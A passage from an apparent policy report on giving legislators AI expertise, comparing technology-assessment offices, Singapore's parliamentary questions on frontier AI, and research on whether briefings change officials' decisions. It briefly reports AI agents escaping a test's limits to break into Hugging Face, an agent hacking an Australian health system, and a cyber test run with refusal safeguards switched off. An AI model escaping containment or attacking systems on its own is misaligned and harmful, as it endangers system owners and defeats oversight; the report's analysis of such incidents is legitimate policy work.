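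Members of the US Congress made this argument about large scientific programmes in the 1960s. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took their expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive's experts. With AI, legislators are even further from the source of the expertise, because the executive's experts depend on the developers for much of what they know.

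### Four ways to give legislators expertise

| Design | Staff | Budget | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | $21.3 million in its last full year | Outside experts and peer review, at the request of committees | Long reports that set out options |
| Technology team at the US Government Accountability Office | 49 in 2019, with plans for 140 | A share of the office's $812 million | Meetings of experts, combined with audit methods | Assessments with policy options, and two-page summaries |
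| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | A small team of advisers, plus doctoral students | A share of the two Houses' budgets | Interviews and outside review | Briefings of a few pages |
| Fellowships | Usually one technologist per office | Mostly outside money | Work as a member's or committee's staff | Advice, questions and draft bills |

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA could start a study only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or after its director had consulted the board. Its reports laid out options without recommending one. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget for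 its last full year is worth about $33 million in 2019 prices, more than three times what Congress gave CAISI to test AI models in 2026.

In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted a smaller government stopped OTA's funding. Critics had long said OTA was slow, since a full study could take 18 months or more, and that it favoured the Democrats, who had dominated Congress throughout its life. The charge of bias came in large part from a report that cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield. But the main argument in the House was that OTA duplicated work. Representative Ron Packard, who led the cut, granted that OTA had done a good job but said other bodies could do the same work, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the National Academies of science, engineering and medicine.

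Later events count against Packard. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019. The complaint about slowness is more convincing today, because an 18-month study of AI agents would be out of date when it appeared.

OTA's founding law is still in force, but the office has no funding. The law lets OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents but bars OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities. A revived OTA could probably force a developer to hand over test results, but it would need a change in the law, or a permissive reading of it, to run its own tests on a model.

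GAO set up a dedicated technology team in 2019. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, lists 44 finished and current assessments since then. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis, and the commercial development of generative AI. One on AI for cybersecurity comes closest to the abilities that AI institutes test in frontier models. In March 2026 GAO also reported on how AI can expose personal data. *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, cited that report as evidence that federal agencies fall short on privacy.

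Congress clearly wants this work. Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, told senators that the technology team had given Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024. It is harder to tell whether the team's AI reports changed anything. Brown counts more than 185 hearings in fiscal 2025 at which members or witnesses cited GAO, but that figure covers everything GAO audits. GAO is also shrinking. Its appropriation has been flat since 2024, and even with the increase it wants for 2027, it would have about 10 per cent fewer staff than three years earlier.

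Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is smaller and quicker. Members started it in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament later made it permanent. Its advisers interview researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, write a short briefing, and send the draft to outside reviewers. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many of the briefings. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and followed it with notes on AI's policy implications and its use in mental health care. The effect of these notes is hard to measure, because MPs rarely mention when one has helped them ask a better question.

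British members also have select committees with their own staff, which can take evidence and press a minister in public. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what developers have to report after such an incident, whether the minister thought those requirements adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how the chair of a public research agency could keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She gave the minister two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer.

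A fellowship is the cheapest way for a legislator to get an expert. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same with technologists since 2016. Fellows usually stay for about a year and work as ordinary staff, so they can explain a model's test results in the hour before a hearing. But someone outside the legislature usually pays them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Critics thought this skewed the debate towards distant dangers. The fellows may well have been right about those dangers, but a legislator who depends on one adviser has few ways to check the advice.

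### How Singapore's Parliament works

Singapore's Parliament has no technology assessment office. Its standing select committees handle matters such as public accounts, petitions and members' privileges, and none covers science or technology. The state does employ foresight staff at the Centre for Strategic Futures, but they work in the Prime Minister's Office. GovTech's Smart Nation Fellowship also places its technologists with the executive.

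Members get most of their information by asking questions, which they submit in advance and ministries prepare answers to. Question time lasts about an hour and a half, and members can follow up on oral answers immediately. When time runs out, ministers answer the remaining questions in writing, with no chance for an immediate follow-up, as happened with several questions about AI in 2026.

Government parliamentary committees are party bodies, although they sound like British select committees. The People's Action Party (PAP) created them in 1987, and only its backbenchers belong. Each committee follows a ministry and can consult a panel of outsiders. PAP members can use the committees to raise doubts with ministers before a policy is final, but the committees cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and the opposition does not hear what they learn.

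Parliament can also set up a select committee on a single subject. In 2018 one on deliberate online falsehoods took public evidence over eight days, including from Facebook, Google and Twitter. The hearings showed that Parliament can question technology companies closely. They also drew complaints about the committee's independence, because its members included the law minister, who led much of the questioning and whose government later legislated on the subject. Parliament has not held a comparable inquiry into frontier AI.

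Up to nine Nominated MPs sit in Singapore's Parliament without standing for election. A parliamentary committee selects them for terms of two and a half years, and they bring experience from areas such as business, the unions and universities. They can speak and ask questions, but cannot vote on the budget or constitutional changes. The scheme could bring an AI researcher into Parliament without creating a new institution.

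Most MPs have other jobs, and Parliament gives each an allowance for a legislative assistant and a secretarial assistant. From 2020 the leader of the opposition could hire three more legislative assistants. In January 2026 the prime minister withdrew that title from Pritam Singh, the Workers' Party chief, after Singh lost an appeal against a conviction for lying to a parliamentary committee. The opposition therefore had less research support than before for that year's AI debates.

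### What members asked about jobs

The February budget included tax breaks, training and free access to premium AI tools. Lee reported in *Budget debate* (2026) that most members who spoke on the first day of the debate wanted the government to track whether this spending produced results. Yip Hon Weng and Mariam Jaafar, both of the PAP, asked which figures the government would publish each year. Suggestions included the number of new roles, the jobs AI displaces, the time it takes to redeploy a worker, and the share of small firms that get past the pilot stage. Singh wanted clear conditions on AI grants and proposed tying part of ministers' pay to the number of good jobs.

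The PAP's own backbenchers asked many of these demanding questions. Jasmin Lau, speaking for the government, said it would move funding from AI adoption towards the harder work of changing how organisations operate. She promised accountability but warned that heavy paperwork could put off small firms. She did not commit to the annual figures that Yip and Jaafar had asked for.

The fullest debate of the year began on 5 May, when Ng Chee Meng, head of the National Trades Union Congress, moved a motion titled "An Artificial Intelligence Transition With No Jobless Growth". He asked Parliament to recognise AI's power to drive the economy and to affirm that growth must remain inclusive, as the journalist Ng Wei Kai reported in *Ng Chee Meng to ask Parliament to affirm no 'jobless growth'* (2026). Two PAP members and Mark Lee, a business leader and Nominated MP, co-sponsored the motion. Over two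 days, 24 members spoke for seven hours, and the House passed it unanimously. Readers can infer little from the vote, because few members of any party would vote for jobless growth.

The speeches reveal more. Koh and Goh (2026), in *Parliament supports motion on 'no jobless growth' amid AI disruption*, describe members from every group bringing specific proposals:

- Vikram Nair of the PAP wanted workers to have a right to know when employers use AI in hiring and appraisals.
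- Sanjeev Tiwari, a union leader and Nominated MP, wanted any company whose AI eliminates roles to have a transition plan for the people affected.
- He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party asked for research on how AI's gains spread across incomes in Singapore, and for public access to the data.
- Her colleague Kenneth Tiong asked for free premium AI tools for all Singaporeans, without a course or union membership as a condition.

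Tan See Leng, the manpower minister, agreed to study a higher income limit for the scheme that supports retrenched workers. He also wanted companies, as far as possible, to notify the government of retrenchments by the workers' last day, and said that more than three-quarters of the notices in 2025 had arrived at least a week before that day. He turned down Tiong's request, saying that not everyone needs frontier tools, and rejected the Workers' Party's ideas for a citizens' payout and redundancy insurance. His main evidence on jobs was that about 6 per cent of firms using AI had reported a smaller headcount, according to Mothership's *Govt won't leave impact of AI disruption up to chance* (2026).

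Parliament worked reasonably well on jobs. Members heard about disappearing entry-level roles from graduates in their constituencies, union leaders sat in the chamber, and the government had a survey to quote. Tan conceded some points and explained why he refused others. But as He Ting Ru's request showed, only the government had the data to measure the effects members were arguing about.

### What members asked about frontier models

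Parliament spent much less time on frontier capabilities. On the day the jobs motion opened, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at MDDI, gave a single reply to questions from four members about AI-enabled attacks, including those that models such as Anthropic's Mythos might make possible. His reply is the most informative statement the government made to Parliament about frontier AI that year (MDDI, 2026).

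Louis Chua of the Workers' Party had asked whether the government had access to Mythos. Tan replied that neither the government nor, as far as he knew, any local bank had access. The government therefore could not test the model itself and relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies. He saw Mythos as part of a steady progression, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber abilities, and expected open models to catch up within months. The Cyber Security Agency was writing that day to the boards of companies that run essential services. Tan added that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents carry out a whole campaign of attacks, but that this was only a matter of time.

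Chua also asked whether the government had the capacity to assess how well Mythos could find unknown software flaws. MDDI (2026) referred him to Tan's reply from the day before. Tan had named the Cyber Security Agency as the lead but had not described its skills or said how many people it had for the work. Members learned that the government lacked access to Mythos, but not whether it could have tested the model if Anthropic had granted access.

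After the Hugging Face break-in, Lee Hui Ying of the PAP asked how the government was assessing the risk, given reports of OpenAI models carrying out attacks on their own. She raised the subject a month before Onwurah did in London. On 5 August, MDDI (2026) referred her to Tan's answer from May, which predated the break-in and described autonomous campaigns as something still to come. Its general advice, such as faster patching, still applied, but the answer could not cover what had changed since then, which was what she had asked about.

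Members of both parties also asked what would make the government turn its AI guidance into binding rules. In May Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party asked what would trigger such a change for AI agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered that it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents, and named no trigger. In July Alex Yeo of the PAP asked at what thresholds high-risk uses of AI would warrant regulation. MDDI (2026) said this depended on the use, the harm and whether existing measures worked, and listed laws that already cover some cases. When a member raised mandatory requirements again in August, MDDI referred to its answer to Yeo.

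The ministry has a reasonable defence, since a threshold it announced in 2026 might be wrong by 2027. Still, it could have named a kind of event, such as an AI agent's attack on a hospital, without committing itself to a test score. Xavier's proposal for conditional rules depends on roughly this sort of commitment.

In October, at least three Singaporean MPs filed questions about a real case, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government health system in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). Josephine Teo replied that no agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. Her reply was carefully worded, and it is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Australia could have said the same for about two months after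 the hack.

Alex Yam of the PAP asked whether developers have to notify the authorities promptly. AsiaOne reported that Tan Kiat How "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems. He also said that Singapore could not wait for others to announce that they were hacking it, but he did not cite any legal duty for developers to report such an incident. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), by the journalist Elysia Tan, notes that existing rules include incident reporting. Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing those rules. Six days later K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore had asked the major technology companies for full transparency and faster sharing of information. They had shown "an attitude of cooperation", he said in CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for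 full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). This was a request, so it did not settle whether developers have to notify the authorities.

The November debate was more technical. It was held on an adjournment motion, which gives one backbencher a short speech at the end of a sitting and a minister a shorter reply, with no vote on any policy. Tin Pei Ling of the PAP argued that AI agents now act on people's behalf and so must be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). She proposed a registry where a bank, for example, could check whose agent was requesting a transfer and whether it had permission.

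Lau supported the aim but said the government would decide later whether the country needs a national registry. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) summarised her reply, which also described work already under way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI firms on a system that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keeps a record for auditors. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. GovTech is developing an internal register of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

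### Which questions worked

Members got the most from narrow questions of fact. Chua asked about access to one named model and received a plain admission of weakness. Tin made one concrete proposal and got a list of projects. Broader questions got less specific answers. In February Darryl David of the PAP asked whether the government had studied whether "rogue sentient AI" could damage defence, finance or transport systems. MDDI (2026) answered that there was no evidence that today's systems are sentient and that it had done no such studies. A technical adviser would have told him to drop the word "sentient", since an agent can do damage without being sentient. By October ministers were answering questions about nearly the same danger.

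Ministers in Singapore will disclose facts when a question is specific, but they avoid committing to future policy however precisely a member words the question. Lim asked exactly what would trigger binding rules, and MDDI did not say. In July Tiong asked how far behind the frontier Singapore could acceptably fall, and MDDI (2026) gave no figure.

British ministers are not obviously more forthcoming than Singapore's. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When a peer asked the next month about the risks of autonomous agents, the minister praised their potential, then advised thoughtfulness about delegating sensitive tasks to them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But British members have a standing committee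 that can pursue a subject after a weak answer, while in Singapore an individual member has to file another question, which may not be reached before time runs out.

### Does a dominant-party parliament need its own experts?

Many Singaporean officials would consider a parliamentary technology office a luxury. The civil service is capable, and its answer on Mythos was franker than some governments would have given. PAP backbenchers can raise doubts with ministers through the party's own committees. Experts are scarce, so hiring an evaluator for Parliament would leave the Cyber Security Agency with one fewer. MPs can already read GAO and POST reports for free. The PAP's majority is also so large that even an excellent briefing is unlikely to change a vote.

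The scarcity argument is strong, and it rules out anything the size of OTA. The other arguments are weaker than they look. A capable civil service makes ministers better informed, which widens the knowledge gap between them and the members who are supposed to check them. MDDI provides most of the technical advice on AI and also writes the answers to members' questions about it. In a country where power changes hands, the opposition usually includes former ministers who know how the departments work and what to ask. The Workers' Party has never governed, so it has nobody with that experience.

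Foreign reports can inform members of parliament about general matters, but not about what Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is able to test. Tiong drew on the work of Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, when he argued that Singapore's economic strategy review had ignored the risk of losing access to frontier models. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026) sets out his argument. His example shows that a determined member can find good analysis without an office to supply it.

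Votes are also the wrong measure of whether expertise is useful. In August the Workers' Party moved a motion on the future economy. The House passed it only after making four amendments, and the party recorded its dissent, according to CNA's *Parliament backs amended WP motion on Singapore's future economy after 9-hour debate* (2026). No research would have altered that result. But a minister has to answer questions even from a lone member, and the answers go on the public record. The public knows about the government's lack of access to Mythos largely because Chua asked about it.

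The case for separate expertise is therefore stronger in Singapore than in a parliament with more rival centres of power, at least on frontier AI capabilities. The case is weaker on jobs, because members already hear from unions, employers and constituents, and need the government's data more than they need advisers.

A team of four or five people would probably be enough. It could write two- or three-page notes within days of a major release or incident, help any member draft questions, and point out when an old answer is no longer accurate. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it might have suggested that Lee Hui Ying ask whether the ministry still stood by Tan's statement about autonomous attacks. The hardest part would be deciding who controls the team. OTA gave both parties equal seats on its board and was still accused of bias. The PAP holds nearly nine-tenths of the elected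 seats, so a board that reflected the membership would give the opposition little say, while an equal one would require the PAP to share control, which it has no electoral reason to do.

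## Briefings and whether they change decisions

After reading a test report, a specialist in a ministry or on a parliamentary staff still has to explain it to someone who has ten minutes and other problems to deal with. A briefing is a short account of a subject for a particular person who will soon have to make a decision or answer questions about it. It has to leave out most of what a scientific report can include, so its quality depends largely on what the writer chooses to keep.

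### Forms of briefing

| Form | Who usually prepares it | What it conveys well | What it conveys badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written note | Ministry officials or parliamentary researchers | Figures, test conditions and a precise request | Answers to doubts the writer did not foresee |
| Meeting | A senior official, an outside expert or a campaigner | Answers to the reader's own questions | Exact numbers, and a record that everyone agrees on |
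| Live demonstration | A developer, an AI institute or a non-profit group | That a capability is real | How often it works, and under what conditions |
| Scenario exercise | Crisis planners or a think tank | Who would have to act, and where their powers end | How likely the scenario is |
| Regular update | An AI institute or a ministry's analysts | How fast things are changing | What one finding means for one ministry |

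A written note can go to several departments, and a minister's office can reread it months later. But each official who clears it may soften a sentence, and it gives the minister no chance to ask questions. A meeting does, if the person who ran or read the tests attends.

Demonstrations persuade people who would skim a table of results. CivAI, an American non-profit, lets officials watch an AI system write a fraudulent email aimed at a specific person. But the presenter picks the example, so an audience that sees one successful attack can't tell whether the model succeeds every time or once in fifty attempts. A salesperson can make a product look reliable in the same way.

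Exercises are better at exposing gaps between institutions. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency runs Exercise Cyber Star, which simulates attacks on essential services. In the earlier example of the payment software, an exercise might have shown the finance ministry that the bank supervisor could not shorten the deadline for fixes without a long consultation, which no note about the model would have revealed. But people tend to remember a vivid invented crisis as if it were a forecast.

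The AI Security Institute writes its trends report partly to show policymakers how quickly AI is developing. A minister who sees the trend is less likely to overreact to one product launch, but someone still has to work out what the trend means for ports or hospitals.

### One report on one page

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest cyber test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it contained no weak path planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

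A one-page brief on the result for Singapore's digital minister might read as follows:

> To the Minister for Digital Development and Information, 4 December 2026: We seek your decision on whether to ask the Cyber Security Agency and the Monetary Authority to report by 18 December on how long owners of essential systems take to install urgent security fixes. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The network had good security and no planted weakness. The median attempt cost $168 in computing and took about 15 hours. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse such requests, and no security team was defending the network. A set-up error also gave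 the model more access at the start than the testers intended, and we do not know how much this helped. An attacker who obtained a model this capable without its safeguards could probably break into some well-built but unwatched networks for a few hundred dollars. Models that anyone can download may reach this level within months, so we should check our defences now. The test does not show that a member of the public can do this with the version on sale, that the model would get past an alert security team, or that anyone has breached a system in Singapore. The evidence comes from one laboratory and one network. British authorities advise organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install urgent fixes within hours.

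The brief opens with the decision so that a minister who stops reading after two lines still knows what the official wants. The official requests information about Singapore's own systems because the British report contains none. Asking for a new rule based on this test alone would be premature.

The brief gives the median cost and time, which are a better guide to what an attacker should expect than the fastest of 12 attempts. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's headline uses the five-hour figure, and the minister may be asked about it. The brief also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs at a median cost of $429. That result supports the finding but doesn't change the decision.

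A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A much lower rate is therefore unlikely on this network, but more runs against the same network would not show how the model does against a different one.

The word "Critical" is missing too, although the institute supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models at that level. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. A minister who read the word without the definition would probably think it meant an emergency.

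The official should expect questions that the written briefing has no room to answer. If the minister asks whether the safeguards solve the problem, the official can say that they help but do not fully solve it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a patient attacker can try more than once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate set of tests, including some on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the top category, so its abilities have clear limits.

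Downloadable models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, but the AI Security Institute warns that this lag does not predict whether they will match the latest jumps in ability. The evidence supports little more than saying that they may reach this level within months.

The minister also does not need to believe that a wave of autonomous attacks is coming to approve the request. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a week before the test results that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Faster fixes would help against those attacks as well. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its technical advice. Thesis9's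 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is a good example of a public account that gives the test conditions alongside the result.

### What Brazilian mayors did with evidence

The best experiment on whether a good brief changes a decision took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which holds a large convention for newly elected mayors. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 attending mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people to a 45-minute session on one cheap policy, sending taxpayers reminder letters. A local presenter explained what trials in other places had found, showed a sample letter, took questions and handed out a printed brief.

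About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the town halls without knowing which mayors had received invitations. In the control group, 32 per cent of towns used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability that a town used them by 10 percentage points.

The 10-point figure is an estimate of the effect on mayors who chose to attend. Because these mayors may have been keener than the rest, Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they invited with all those they did not, then scaled up the difference to account for low attendance. The average effect of an invitation was therefore only about four points. The standard error on the 10-point estimate is 5.3, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21. The result is encouraging, but a true effect half as large would not be surprising.

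Officials in the tax departments also had more accurate beliefs about the letters if their mayor had attended, so the information had spread within the town hall. This is rare direct evidence of the steps Zahra and George call assimilation and transformation. It is less clear which part of the session worked. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

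Their other experiment tested whether politicians want evidence. It involved 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, from 579 towns. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then learn what a real study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

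The officials still paid too little attention to sample size. One study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. If nothing else about the studies mattered, an ideal reasoner would have given the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight relative to prior beliefs, but the officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

### How officials misread results

Vivalt and Coville (2023) examined this weakness more closely in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* by surveying 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The policymakers expected programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and were more certain, although they knew less about those programmes.

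The comparison in the experiment is with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for combining an old belief with new evidence. In its simplest form the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

V₁ is the variance of the old belief (how unsure the person was) and V₂ is the variance of the study result (how imprecise it is). Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study is precise, with a variance of 0.25, k is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 3.6. If it is imprecise, with a variance of 4, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4. Someone who ignores precision might estimate about 3 in both cases.

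Vivalt and Coville asked people to assign probabilities to possible effects, showed them invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, and asked again. They randomly varied the width of the results' confidence intervals. People changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse, and they reacted too little to the width of the interval. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than policymakers'.

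The two studies disagree about good news. Vivalt and Coville found a tendency to favour it, while Hjort and colleagues found none on average. Neither study settles the question, because Hjort and colleagues' Brazilian estimates are imprecise, especially for the larger studies, and Vivalt and Coville's bad news concerned hypothetical programmes. The finding on precision is more secure because both studies' results point in the same direction.

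In Vivalt and Coville's experiments, people responded better to precision when they saw the sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. "All 12 attempts" is therefore better for a minister than an interval of 78 to 100 per cent, provided the brief adds that there was only one network.

Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied how US federal officials value programmes of different sizes. The elasticity was about 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the value officials gave it by only about 26 per cent. Two simple aids raised the elasticity to a little over 0.5, so that doubling the impact raised the value by about 44 per cent. One aid showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. The brief on Zero Energy uses both ideas by comparing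 GPT-6.2 Astra with a model that failed every time and giving the cost of a single attempt.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

Clear evidence is often not enough to change a government's decisions. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government letters and messages. The cities hardly needed a briefing, because they had agreed to the trials and the results concerned their own residents. Yet they went on to use the new version in only 27 per cent of cases.

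The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes a city would keep. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities kept 67 per cent of these changes, compared with 12 per cent when the trial had introduced a new message. An existing letter goes out every year anyway, so the improved wording goes with it, whereas a new letter requires someone to find the money, compile the addresses and remember to send it after the researchers have left.

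The cities did not choose at random between old and new messages, so other differences between the two kinds of trial may explain part of the gap. But the gap is very large, and inertia is a more natural explanation for it than ignorance.

### From tax letters to frontier models

These studies concern programmes that governments have run many times. A mayor who hears about reminder letters learns that a specific action is cheap and works. Hearing about Zero Energy alerts a minister to a danger, but the minister still needs separate evidence on what to do about it, and nobody has run randomised trials of rules for frontier models. Hjort and colleagues could wait up to two years to see what mayors did, but a finding about a particular AI model may be out of date in six months.

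The 10-point effect in Brazil therefore cannot be used to estimate what an AI briefing would achieve. The effect is probably smaller for a contested decision, such as imposing a legal duty on developers, because few people oppose reminder letters and the letters bring in money.

The findings about how people read evidence carry over better, because they concern habits that depend little on the subject. A minister who overlooks the difference between a large study and a small one is likely to overlook the difference between one practice network and 50. The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI. It could make a minister too slow to accept a warning about AI, or too quick to believe a company's promise of growth, but Vivalt and Coville did not test either.

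The lesson from the American cities may be the most useful one for Singapore. The Monetary Authority already writes to banks about technology risks, and the Cyber Security Agency sets requirements for essential services. An official is more likely to get a finding used by adding it to the next letter or update to the requirements than by proposing a new scheme for AI.

### Campaigners who brief lawmakers

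Hjort and colleagues chose a policy supported by good trials, and a trusted organisation hosted the session. Politicians usually hear from people with more of a stake in the answer. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the experiment, warns of local leaders overloaded by "numerous motivated actors" who offer selective evidence.

ControlAI is a British non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems because it believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from Superintelligence*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025), reports that the group met more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest were from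 the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Usually two people from ControlAI explained the risk in plain language, cited public warnings by leading AI scientists, and asked for support. García Martínez found that very few of the lawmakers were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the campaign.

That is an impressive number for a small group, and the account is useful for learning how such meetings go, but it has serious gaps as evidence that briefings change minds. The four legislatures and the Lords have roughly 1,750 members, so the 70 were about one in 25, and a lawmaker who accepts a meeting about extinction is probably more worried about it than one who does not. Some of the supporters may have already held the same view. ControlAI also decides what counts as success and has an interest in reporting it, since donors and potential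 recruits see the figures.

Hjort and colleagues had the same problem, since mayors chose whether to attend, and solved it by inviting people at random. A campaign group could do something similar at little cost. It could randomly split a list of lawmakers into two halves, invite one in spring and the other in autumn, and count how many in each half asked a question about AI in parliament over the summer. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, even those who never replied.

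Large official briefings have a different selection problem. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader in the US Senate, held nine closed forums on AI with more than 150 participants from companies, unions, universities and campaign groups. The organisers picked the speakers, so senators heard the range of opinion the organisers thought reasonable. The forums led to a list of policy ideas for committees to consider, released in May 2024. The forums may have taught senators a good deal, but nobody measured what they knew before and after.

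### Is willingness the real obstacle?

Sceptics think this effort addresses the wrong problem. They argue that politicians mostly know enough, or could find out with a phone call, but fail to act because they would lose money, votes or an industry's goodwill. More briefings would then make everyone feel that progress was being made without changing the decision. The AI cases already described give this view some support. American officials put export controls on Anthropic's models with little regard for their own institute's tests, and Singapore's digital ministry did not say what would trigger binding rules when members asked.

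Telling mayors about reminder letters probably made them more likely to adopt them, so unwillingness was probably not the only obstacle. Hjort and colleagues also compared mayors who could stand for re-election with those in their final term. The two groups were about equally likely to attend and to adopt the letters. The study found no sign that electoral incentives determined these choices, but it was too small to rule out moderate differences between the groups.

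This was arguably an easy case, because mayors want tax revenue, the letters cost little, and no lobby opposes them. The experiment shows that politicians sometimes fail to adopt a policy they would welcome because they lack information about it. It doesn't show whether information would also lead them to adopt policies they would rather avoid.

The American cities are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they first appear. Officials there had the knowledge and usually did nothing, but they had been willing to run the trials, and their later choices depended much more on whether a letter already existed than on any sign of political reluctance. General willingness was not enough to get a new letter sent. Vivalt and Coville add a further complication, which is that a minister can read a brief, want to act on it and still get it wrong, for instance by treating a result from one network as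 proof about every network.

The objection is about half right for AI. When a decision imposes little burden and an existing body can carry it out, information seems to help a lot. For example, the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of essential-service companies within a month of the Mythos announcement. But a private note to the minister, however good, is unlikely to be enough when the decision would delay a profitable product or impose a duty on companies the government is trying to attract.

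Even then, a briefing can make refusing politically harder. If the note on Zero Energy stays in the minister's office, the minister can leave the deadline for security fixes at a month without political consequences, but will have to justify that deadline once members of parliament and bank customers have read the same facts. This is an argument for publishing as much of a briefing as security allows, and for briefing backbenchers as well as ministers. None of the four studies tested this effect, since all of them examined what officials do when they receive information privately.

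## Measuring how far an economy's jobs are exposed to AI

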